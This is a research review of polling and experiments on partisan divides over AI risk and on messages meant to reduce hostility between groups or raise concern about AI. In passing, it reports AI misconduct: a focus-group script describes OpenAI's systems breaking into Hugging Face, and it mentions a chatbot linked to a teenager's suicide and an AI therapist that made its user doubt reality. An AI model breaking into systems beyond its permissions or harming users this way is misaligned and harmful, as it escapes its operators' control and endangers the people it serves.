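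Voters may also worry less about a technology when their party is in power, whatever its leaders say about it. Democrats may have turned against AI because of the executives who sided with Trump, or because they became more worried about jobs. Some people may have changed party rather than their views on AI. Most polls survey different people each time, so they can't distinguish a Republican who stopped worrying from a worried Republican who became an independent.

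Interviewing the same people before and after a leader's statement would give good evidence for elite cues. Annenberg could reinterview the 1,241 people it has already interviewed twice. If the "hoax" remark worked as a cue, worry should have fallen more among Republicans who heard it than among those who didn't. Their views on data centres should have changed less, because the remark was about human extinction. Repeating Fox's question about AI taking control of humans would be another good test, because 61 per cent of MAGA supporters were very worried before their leader dismissed the idea. A large fall among them and a small one among other Republicans would be hard to explain by China or jobs.

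A randomised experiment would be stronger still, because people who heard the remark may differ in other ways from those who missed it. Researchers could show some Republicans the "hoax" claim with Trump's name on it, others the same claim without a name, and others a warning from Bannon. The difference between the first two groups' responses would be the effect of the messenger. Until someone does this, elite cues are a plausible explanation of the American gap, and the September polls neither confirm nor refute it.

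### Opinion outside the United States

A seven-country study suggests that worry about AI need not divide people by politics. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of invented regulations that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. This design lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters on its own.

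People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it put safety first. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small in China to distinguish from chance. People also preferred governmental and international control overall, but these preferences were only about a quarter as large, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

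Respondents' position on the left–right scale made no difference to which regulations they preferred or whether they thought AI needed regulating. Their views depended instead on how risky and unpredictable they thought AI was and how much they expected it to affect them. This fits the idea that the American gap depends on something about American politics, such as its party leaders. But Lundgren and Tallberg pooled the seven countries for this analysis, so a division in one of them could disappear in the average. Left–right ideology is also different from party loyalty, since voters can follow a party leader on AI even if the issue doesn't naturally belong to the left or the right.

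### Party division and the dispute between the camps

None of these polls measures the dispute between safety advocates and their critics. A Republican who tells a pollster that AI is developing at about the right speed is not necessarily an accelerationist, and a Democrat who worries about inequality may never have heard of Gebru or the distraction argument. Both camps' arguments also cross party lines. Bannon shares the safety advocates' fear of superintelligence, and many Democrats share the ethics critics' distrust of technology companies.

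The polls offer some evidence on whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about other harms, which the camps dispute. If it did, the party more worried about one might be less worried about the other. In the October poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, and also more likely to see a high risk of greater inequality. This doesn't support the idea that the public treats the two concerns as rivals, but the evidence is weak because it compares parties rather than individuals and measures worry rather than attention or money.

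Pollsters have often asked what people believe about AI, but rarely how they feel towards those who disagree. The Axios Harris scores come closest, but they are ratings of companies. To measure affective polarisation, a survey could ask people to rate "scientists who warn that AI could cause human extinction" and "researchers who think those warnings distract from present harms" on a scale from cold to warm. Repeating both questions every year would show whether voters were starting to dislike either group and whether that dislike followed party lines.

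Safety advocates have persuaded many more people that AI is dangerous than that they should vote on the issue. YouGov found in 2026 that 41 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that some technology would end the human race. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that summer, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

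## Experiments and field studies from other political disputes

Most psychology experiments on reducing hostility between groups concern race, religion, caste or political party, and the participants are usually students or ordinary voters. They are still the best evidence on whether communication can change how people feel about opponents, because researchers chose at random who received a message or met the other group.

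Researchers have tested several ideas about what makes people less hostile. People may dislike each other less after they have met, and working towards the same goal may bring them together. They may also soften when they learn what their opponents really think, or listen more readily to an argument that starts from their own values.

### Contact between groups

The American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact reduces prejudice if the groups meet as equals, share goals, cooperate and have the support of authorities. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies of about 250,000 people. More contact went with less prejudice in 94 per cent of the samples, and the average correlation was −0.21.

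Only about 5 per cent of those samples came from experiments. In a survey, the correlation could arise because tolerant people seek out contact. Pettigrew and Tropp replied that the link was stronger (−0.28) where people had no choice about meeting. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, kept only studies that assigned contact at random and measured prejudice at least a day after it began, which left 27. Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of the 27 comparisons they could make, by 0.39 standard deviations on average. But the larger studies found smaller effects, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. In the three studies whose researchers had committed to an analysis plan in advance, the average effect was close to zero.

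Many more researchers now register their plans before they see the results. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe 2025) covers only preregistered experiments, while *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard 2026) also includes unregistered ones but leaves out online contact.

| Review | Evidence | Average fall in prejudice (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys | about 0.43 |
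| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 randomised studies | 0.39 overall, 0.02 in the three with analysis plans |
| Lowe | 41 pre-registered experiments | 0.08 for contact alone, 0.13 when combined with other activities |
| Clochard | 61 papers on randomised in-person contact | 0.29 overall, 0.15 in registered studies |

An effect of 0.08 would move a yes-or-no answer from 50 to 54 per cent. Lowe's and Clochard's figures for registered studies differ, but both are well below the older averages.

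Contact also seems to improve people's relations with the individuals they meet more than with the group those individuals belong to. In one experiment that Lowe describes, Iraqi Christians played football in all-Christian or mixed Christian–Muslim teams. Those in mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to be training with Muslims six months after the programme ended, but the researcher detected no effect on whether they visited a restaurant in Mosul or gave money to a mixed charity. Lowe also compared outcomes within the same experiments and found that effects on attitudes to the whole group were 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller than effects on relations that included the people met. Clochard is more optimistic and found that contact improved both kinds of outcome.

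### Shared goals

The most famous study of shared goals took place at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, in 1954. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 boys aged about eleven into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals and films only gave them more chances to fight. The staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a stalled truck. The share of friends that boys chose from the other group rose from about 7 per cent in both groups to 36 per cent in one and 23 per cent in the other.

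The study had no comparison group without shared problems to solve, so the boys might have calmed down anyway once the tournament ended. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the historian Gina Perry argues that the staff helped stir up the hostility. She also describes a camp Sherif had run the year before, where the boys stayed friends and became suspicious of the adults instead.

Lowe ran a better-controlled test in Indian cricket leagues, randomly assigning men to teams and opponents. Men whose teammates all came from other castes later picked about 50 per cent more other-caste players for a future match. Playing against other castes had, if anything, a negative effect, though Lowe could not estimate it precisely. Paying players for their own performance rather than their team's did not remove the benefit of being teammates.

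Clochard found the opposite pattern across experiments. Those with stronger common goals tended to have smaller effects. This comparison is weaker evidence than the cricket leagues because the experiments differed in many other ways. Researchers may also have written up studies without common goals only when the results were striking.

The kind of shared work may matter too. In a West Bengal factory, a researcher randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu or mixed Hindu–Muslim teams. Mixing lowered output on tasks that needed constant coordination and made no difference to output on other tasks. Yet Hindus' attitudes to Muslims tended to improve only when the work needed that coordination.

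### Arguing from the audience's values

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer study moral reframing, which means supporting a position with values the audience already holds. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), they asked liberals to write a message that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage. Only 9 per cent appealed to values that conservatives tend to stress, such as loyalty. Feinberg and Willer then wrote messages that did appeal to the audience's values. Conservatives were more favourable to same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans, and liberals were more favourable to military spending after reading that the armed forces help poor people to advance.

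In an earlier paper, *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), they found that a message about contamination and purity largely removed the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. These experiments typically had a few hundred participants, who gave their opinions straight after reading, so they don't show whether the change lasted. The experiments also measured opinions on an issue rather than feelings about opponents, so a conservative persuaded to support clean air laws may dislike environmentalists as much as before.

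### The comparison of 25 treatments

Separate experiments are hard to compare because they use different people and questions. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by testing all 25 at once on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. The researchers chose the treatments from 252 submitted by academics and people who run bridge-building projects.

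They measured dislike by asking how warmly participants felt towards the other party's supporters and by letting participants share 50 cents with one of those supporters. The results below combine the two measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What participants saw or did | Fall in dislike (points) |
|---|---|
| Watched pairs of British people with opposed politics getting on | 10.5 |
| Read that most people in both parties are tired of polarisation | 10.2 |
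| Read that both parties share an American identity | 9.2 |
| Watched Americans talk about what others miss about them | 9.0 |
| Read that everyone shares the same moral foundations but applies them differently | 5.1 |
| Learned how much the parties' supporters agree on eight policies | 3.4 |
| Read that opponents hold their views because of painful experiences | 2.1 |
| Imagined having been born into different circumstances | 1.8 |
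| Read that their own party would dominate politics | none |

Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced dislike. Those that presented likeable people or a shared identity worked best, and those that showed agreement on policy did much less. If AI researchers respond in the same way, a list of the measures that safety advocates and their critics both support will do little to reduce their dislike of each other.

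The treatments changed support for democratic norms much less than they changed dislike, and the two often didn't change together. Only six treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept an election defeat. The message about a majority tired of polarisation, which was the second best at reducing dislike, slightly increased support for undemocratic practices. Across the 25 treatments, the effect on dislike had a correlation of 0.25 with the effect on support for undemocratic practices and about zero with the effect on support for political violence. Researchers and practitioners had predicted correlations of around 0.5. Treatments that reduced dislike tended to make people more willing to see the parties cooperate, but only six had a statistically significant effect on this willingness.

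Correcting false beliefs about opponents was better at protecting democratic norms. In one treatment, participants estimated how many of their opponents supported undemocratic actions and then learned the true figure, which was quite low. Their own support for such actions fell by 5.8 points, the largest effect of any treatment on that outcome. A plausible reason is that people feel entitled to break democratic norms first when they expect their opponents to break them.

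*Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization* (2024) casts doubt on such corrections. Sean Westwood and colleagues surveyed 9,810 American partisans and found that individuals' beliefs about the other party's support for violence and undemocratic practices varied greatly over time. If these beliefs keep changing anyway, a correction may not last long.

One treatment was a video showing countries where democracy had collapsed, ending with the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. It reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for political violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. This is a reason to test warnings of catastrophe on more than one outcome and audience.

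### Why the effects fade

Voelkel and colleagues questioned some participants again about two weeks later. Six of the ten treatments they followed up still reduced dislike, but on average the effects had shrunk to about a third of their original size.

Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), in *Why Depolarization is Hard*, reached a similar result by combining 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average treatment improved feelings by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks. They also ran two large experiments to test whether giving several treatments in one sitting or repeating them would work better. Neither approach produced a lasting remedy. They conclude that such treatments are useful for studying the psychology of polarisation but are not, on their own, "a scalable solution for reducing societal-level conflict" (quoted in Keskintürk, 2025, *Experiments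 Can’t Reduce Partisan Animosity*).

The most likely explanation is that people return to the influences that made them hostile. A ten-minute video has to counter years of news, friends and campaign speeches, and the speeches continue afterwards. Olson's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) reports that the researchers blame the behaviour of political leaders and the incentives that reward conflict. They still regard genuine dialogue as the most effective tool, though it is hard to provide on a large scale.

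### What people talk about

The effect of dialogue depends partly on its subject. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls between strangers. In the first experiment, 478 people talked for about 12 minutes about their idea of a perfect day. Only some knew that their partner was from the other party. Afterwards, those who knew felt 9 degrees warmer towards the other party's voters than those who did not, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three months later the difference had vanished.

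The second experiment, with 338 people, added two political topics. Some pairs explained what they liked about their own party, and others what they disliked about their partner's. The perfect-day conversation raised warmth again, but neither political conversation had a statistically significant effect on it. People in the pairs that praised their own parties felt less listened to. Those who criticised each other's parties came away thinking dialogue between the parties was more important. Santoro and Broockman suggest people may accept some criticism of their own party more easily than praise of the other.

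Even the friendly conversations did not change how people said they would vote, their policy views or their support for cooperation between the parties in Congress. The participants had also volunteered to talk to a stranger, and many who signed up never had a conversation because of technical problems and dropouts.

Political discussion can reduce polarisation in other settings. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports that voters who talked with a supporter of another party rated that party's supporters 1.2 points higher on an 11-point scale than people still waiting for their discussion. The gain was smaller when the two disagreed. The effects do not always fade. CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* describes conversations between supporters of opposing parties that reduced hostility for at least three months. This appears to be the American video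 experiment that Braghieri, Schwardmann and Tripodi present in *Talking across the Aisle*. People had expected to feel uncomfortable, but they enjoyed talking to an opponent as much as to someone from their own party.

### How climate change became partisan

A scientific warning can divide the public along party lines when party leaders take it up, as happened with climate change. In the late 1990s, just under half of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats and about two fifths of Republicans thought so, even though the evidence had become stronger.

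People often blame polarisation over climate change on think tanks and companies that spread doubt about the science. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula tested this explanation against news coverage in *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018). They found that politicians, especially Democrats, became more prominent in climate stories as the issue gained attention, while well-known sceptics appeared much less. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), they compared the timing of politicians' messages with opinion polls and concluded that Republicans had partly reacted against Democratic leaders who championed climate action. People can therefore turn against a position when they learn that their opponents hold it. Timing alone can't prove this, because politicians also respond to public opinion.

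Scientists' own messages seem to have had less influence. *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) found that American concern from 2002 to 2010 followed the economy and the statements and votes of politicians, and that efforts to spread scientific information made little difference. In a later experiment, researchers told more than 10,000 people in 27 countries that nearly all climate scientists agree. This corrected people's estimates of that agreement and made them slightly more worried, but did not raise support for public action.

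The messenger's party matters in experiments too. Benegal and Scruggs, in *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (2018), attributed corrections of false climate claims to scientists, Democrats or Republicans. Corrections from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's usual position, worked best.

These findings favour recruiting trusted messengers in both parties before the issue becomes associated with either one. That is still possible for AI, because Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both warn about superintelligence and the differences between the parties are modest. But if Sanders is the safety campaign's best-known politician, Republicans may come to see worrying about AI as left-wing. Safety advocates also have a weaker scientific claim than climate campaigners, who could point to near-unanimous agreement on the cause of warming, because AI researchers disagree widely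 about how serious the catastrophic risks are.

### What carries over to specialists and campaigners

The dispute between safety advocates and ethics critics involves perhaps a few thousand specialists and campaigners, many of whom know each other's names. In a group this small, it matters less if contact improves people's feelings only toward the individuals they meet. A Democrat who befriends one Republican may still dislike tens of millions of others, but in AI research a few dozen authors account for many of the connections between safety and ethics. Better relations among them could affect both fields, even if their feelings about the other camp as a whole stayed the same.

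The factory experiment suggests giving safety advocates and their critics work in which each side needs the other, such as designing an evaluation together. The cricket leagues are a reason to be cautious about public debates, which put the two sides on opposing teams.

Equal status will be harder to arrange. In a Mexican experiment described by Lowe, supporters of rival parties worked together for ten minutes on a task with a reward. Some pairs knew that both partners' answers counted equally, and others knew that only one partner's answers counted. Both kinds of contact made people more tolerant at first, but only the effect of equal contact lasted. A workshop where a safety funder pays and chooses the questions looks more like the unequal version, even if everyone is polite.

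Conversation about a perfect day is a poor model for researchers who disagree about their work, because they still have to review each other's papers even if they get along. The weak results for political topics don't show how these researchers would respond to discussing their disagreements either. Santoro and Broockman's strangers had about a quarter of an hour and no agreed method, whereas specialists can spend days on a single claim and check the evidence together.

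Professional opponents also have more to lose than voters, who risk little by feeling warmer towards the other party. A campaigner may lose donors by praising an opponent, and a researcher may depend on a grant from a funder that has taken a side. None of the short treatments changed such incentives. Funders could change some of them by paying for joint work, but the experiments with voters can't show how well that would work.

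There is less evidence about activists, but it is more encouraging. In *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists*, Kalla and Broockman studied people who contact voters on behalf of campaigns. They argue that trying to persuade someone in person can reduce the activist's own hostility, because it gives the activist a chance to hear the other person's perspective. A safety advocate who tries to persuade ethics critics in person might therefore come to think better of them, even without changing anyone's mind.

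Some ethics critics may fear that friendly relations would weaken their campaigns. *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* gives this fear some support. Across 98 studies of disadvantaged groups, members who had more contact with other groups perceived slightly less injustice and were slightly less inclined to collective action. The correlations were only −0.07 and −0.06, varied a good deal between studies, and may have causes other than contact. Ethics researchers as a profession are not a disadvantaged group in the sense those studies use, although some of the people they speak for are.

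Unlike most experimental participants, leading specialists also send cues as well as receive them. One treatment in the megastudy was a short film in which the rival candidates for governor of Utah promised to respect the result of the 2020 election. It reduced support for political violence by 2 points, though it had one of the smaller effects on dislike. A prominent safety advocate and a prominent ethics critic could make a similar film condemning threats against AI researchers without either conceding anything about extinction risk.

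## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Researchers have also tested messages about AI itself, mostly on ordinary readers in the United States. One of the largest projects tested part of the distraction argument.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first surveyed 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits, each through five headlines with their opening lines. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi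 used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that tone would not differ between groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much reading the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

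| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made readers take catastrophe somewhat more seriously. Only one result was in the direction the distraction argument predicts. In the second study, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third study did not replicate this fall. Based on its figures, it could have failed to detect a fall of up to about 0.2 points, but probably not one of 0.42.

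Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, which is unsurprising because the question covered ten years and some immediate harms are already happening. They rated the two kinds of harm about equally on impact.

One premise of the distraction argument is that attention to existential risk comes at the expense of present harms, and these experiments test it only for readers' concern. Readers can rate both dangers highly, but grant money and legislative hearings are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction, treating the result as evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*,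 saying that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

Arvind Narayanan, who had argued in 2023 that more urgent harms should take priority over extinction risk, responded to the study by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument was also wrong about policy, because the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's executive order, even without cooperating. That judgement is based on a few cases and would be hard to test with an experiment.

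Some people do think extinction competes with other problems, but often those problems lie outside AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the 26 per cent of the public who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The most common reason, given by 36 per cent of them, was that other priorities mattered more, and many named climate change. The statement invites that reply by calling the risk a "global priority".

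### Which themes people rank highest

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think that warnings of extinction have failed to move people to act, even if they haven't harmed other causes. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents participants from rating every message as important.

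Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last overall. The abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

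Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the messages failed because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. By contrast, news of a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot drew great public interest in August 2025, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries that June, 60 per cent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore recommend leading with jobs, relationships and mental health. They expect worry about these to make AI a higher priority for voters, which would create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks.

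The four authors work in advocacy and communication, at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious motive for making such warnings look weak. But they had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in their previous research, and they present the message test as validation of that research.

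The test only ranked the messages against each other, so a person who found all 18 convincing could have given the same answers as a person who found none convincing. Nobody signed a petition, and there was no comparison group that saw no messages. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could noticeably change its average. One about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst equally often. Even that score is weak support for making mental health one of the three leading themes.

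The results do not favour the ethics critics' agenda in general either. Inequality, which is closer to their concerns than to the safety advocates', did almost as badly as extinction, and none of the six themes was bias, surveillance or the treatment of data workers. The winning theme, jobs, also had a weakness, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

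### Whether worry about jobs leads to measures against catastrophe

Safety advocates have another reason to hesitate over this advice, which is that a campaign about jobs or children may succeed and still produce laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk. Parents alarmed by chatbots may ask for age checks, and workers afraid of automation may ask for retraining or a tax on robots. A legislature could grant all of this and still let companies release a dangerous model without testing it.

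The largest experiment on political messages about AI and work gives some support to this worry. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about how AI and automation would affect the economy. Among those who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced one raised it by 4 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

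All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on large technology companies, rather than for any one remedy. The nine policies listed ranged from a robot tax to unemployment benefits, and only "stronger regulations on AI and social media" came close to what safety advocates want. The survey therefore can't show whether people frightened about their jobs would also back testing AI systems for dangerous abilities.

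The pessimistic statement also did not make people more willing to sign a petition, the kind of action Trippenbach and colleagues hope to inspire. The optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing, by about 3 points each. Around 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign one of the three petitions, but the number of signatures on the petition website equalled only about 3 per cent of the sample. Message tests that measure only what people say they would do may therefore mislead campaigners.

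Battiston and colleagues, unusually, measured issue polarisation, by comparing how many people chose the optimistic and pessimistic petitions with how many chose a balanced one. Among people willing to sign any petition, the balanced statement raised the balanced petition's share by 6.1 percentage points and the optimistic statement by 3.9. Statements mostly moved people who started with the opposite view, but some of the apparent moderation came from people with firmer views dropping out. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, with an American presidential election in between, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

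Two more recent sources suggest that voters may support safety measures without first being persuaded that AI could cause a catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. They supported six measures, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI oversight, ran a poll that asked several policy questions in more than one form, each time setting an option against the strongest objection to it. The institute reported that support for oversight held across the different wordings.

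If these results hold, safety advocates could start with jobs and children as long as they also named the measures they wanted. Engagious recommends a script that goes from present problems to recent incidents, then catastrophe, and finally specific laws. That order lets advocates talk about both present harms and extinction, although Engagious did not compare it with any other order.

### Fear, hope and personal detail

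Before the large experiments, safety advocates and students ran smaller ones, mostly to find out whether warnings change minds. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study of 500 Americans and Dutch people, who read an article or watched a video about extinction from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos had a larger effect than articles. The study had no comparison group, and the non-profit, which exists to raise awareness of such risks, did not check how long the change lasted. Participants could also have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for.

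In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52 per cent of readers said that a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. This is weak evidence that the article changed their views, because readers were estimating their own change in concern.

Johanna Roniger ran a better-controlled test with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. One group read an article that focused on the dangers of advanced AI, a second read a hopeful one about efforts to reduce them, and a third read a mixture of the two. A control group read none of these.

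The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Nine per cent of its readers called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was also highest among its readers. All three articles increased support for regulation by a federal agency compared with the control. The hopeful article increased it slightly more than the others, but that difference could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and were more likely to think that regulation would work. The frightening and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intention to read and talk about the subject.

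Fear therefore seems to suit a campaign for a pause, while a campaign for a regulator also has to convince people that the regulator would be effective. But there was only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Roniger also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Ethics critics complained that phrases in the pause letter such as "powerful digital minds" mislead the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined this complaint in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, an experiment in which 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about AI. Half read a version that described AI systems as thinking and deciding, and the other half read the same content without such language. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on almost every question,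 including who is responsible when an AI system does harm. Reading such language every day for years might still have an effect.

Another 97 people read what Hou and colleagues called the Doomsday packet, three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The first result is more reliable, because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The safety-testing questions differed between the two rounds, which may explain part of that change. The packet did not noticeably change readers' views on whether AI would replace human workers. The evidence was inconclusive on whether it made them more afraid of losing control of AI, which is safety advocates' central fear.

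Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a takeover by AI is too remote from people's lives to engage them. They acknowledge that the 1983 television film *The Day After* moved public opinion by showing a nuclear war that had never happened, but respond that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Personal memory may not be the only way to make a danger feel close, however. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people spent several minutes writing a story, with an AI system's help, about how an unfamiliar event would disrupt their own lives. One experiment, with 1,007 people, dealt with cuts to science funding, and the other, with 894, dealt with a cyberattack on satellites.

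Writers felt closer to the risk than people who read an expert's story on the same subject, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Their support for policies to address it rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Neither experiment concerned AI risk, and a delayed medical appointment is much easier to imagine than an AI takeover. But the experiments do show that how abstract a danger seems depends partly on how a message presents it, and that people can come to feel close to a problem without changing their minds much about what to do.

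### Who delivers the warning

Safety advocates are already acting on the belief that the messenger matters, though experiments so far offer them little guidance. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an event in Berkeley, California, where people who normally make videos about romance novels, climate change or technology tips learned how to tell their followers about rogue AI.

The most direct evidence comes from the Engagious focus groups. In July, Engagious told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's systems had broken into Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. This version was much more persuasive, and many people were horrified.

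The contrast is plausible, because listeners don't need to trust the heads of AI companies to find an incident convincing. But Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores for the two rounds, and it also changed other parts of the script. For example, the August version added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI was making people stupid with the claim that it was dehumanising them. A proper test would randomly assign people from the same pool to one of the two scripts.

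Conservatives in the focus groups accepted government regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. In Roniger's earlier experiment, Republicans also saw higher risks than other participants but supported regulation less. In a comment, Roniger named the choice of communicator as a subject for further research. Republicans who already fear AI may respond better to a different remedy, or to a trusted person proposing it, than to another warning.

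None of these experiments shows how a party leader's endorsement would change the response to a warning. Battiston and colleagues used an invented politician so that readers would not connect the statement with a real one. Their finding that political messages about AI made people more moderate may therefore not apply to messages from Trump or Sanders.

### Outreach to machine-learning researchers

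Safety advocates have long considered AI researchers the most important audience to persuade. In March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 of them, presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their reactions. According to Field, Gates found that they preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers and had less patience with philosophy. The interviews showed what researchers liked to read, which may differ from what would change their minds.

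In Field's later survey, which drew on these interviews, a short reading barely changed the experts' opinions, and their comments help to explain why. One of the passages was a dramatic account of superintelligence arriving within a few years, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Several readers complained about extrapolation, and one said that anybody with a scientific brain knows a trend can't be used to predict the future. Another found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Readers responded most favourably to the explanation of alignment by Stuart Russell, who works in their field.

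Experts also seemed harder to persuade than newcomers at a public event in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the book's co-author and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes and then spent about 35 minutes answering counterarguments from Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

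The average estimate rose by 12 points among people who knew a little about the subject and by 3 among those who knew a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts become more sceptical. The audience was also unusual, since it had chosen to attend a talk with that title and already put the risk at about even odds. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of its two authors.

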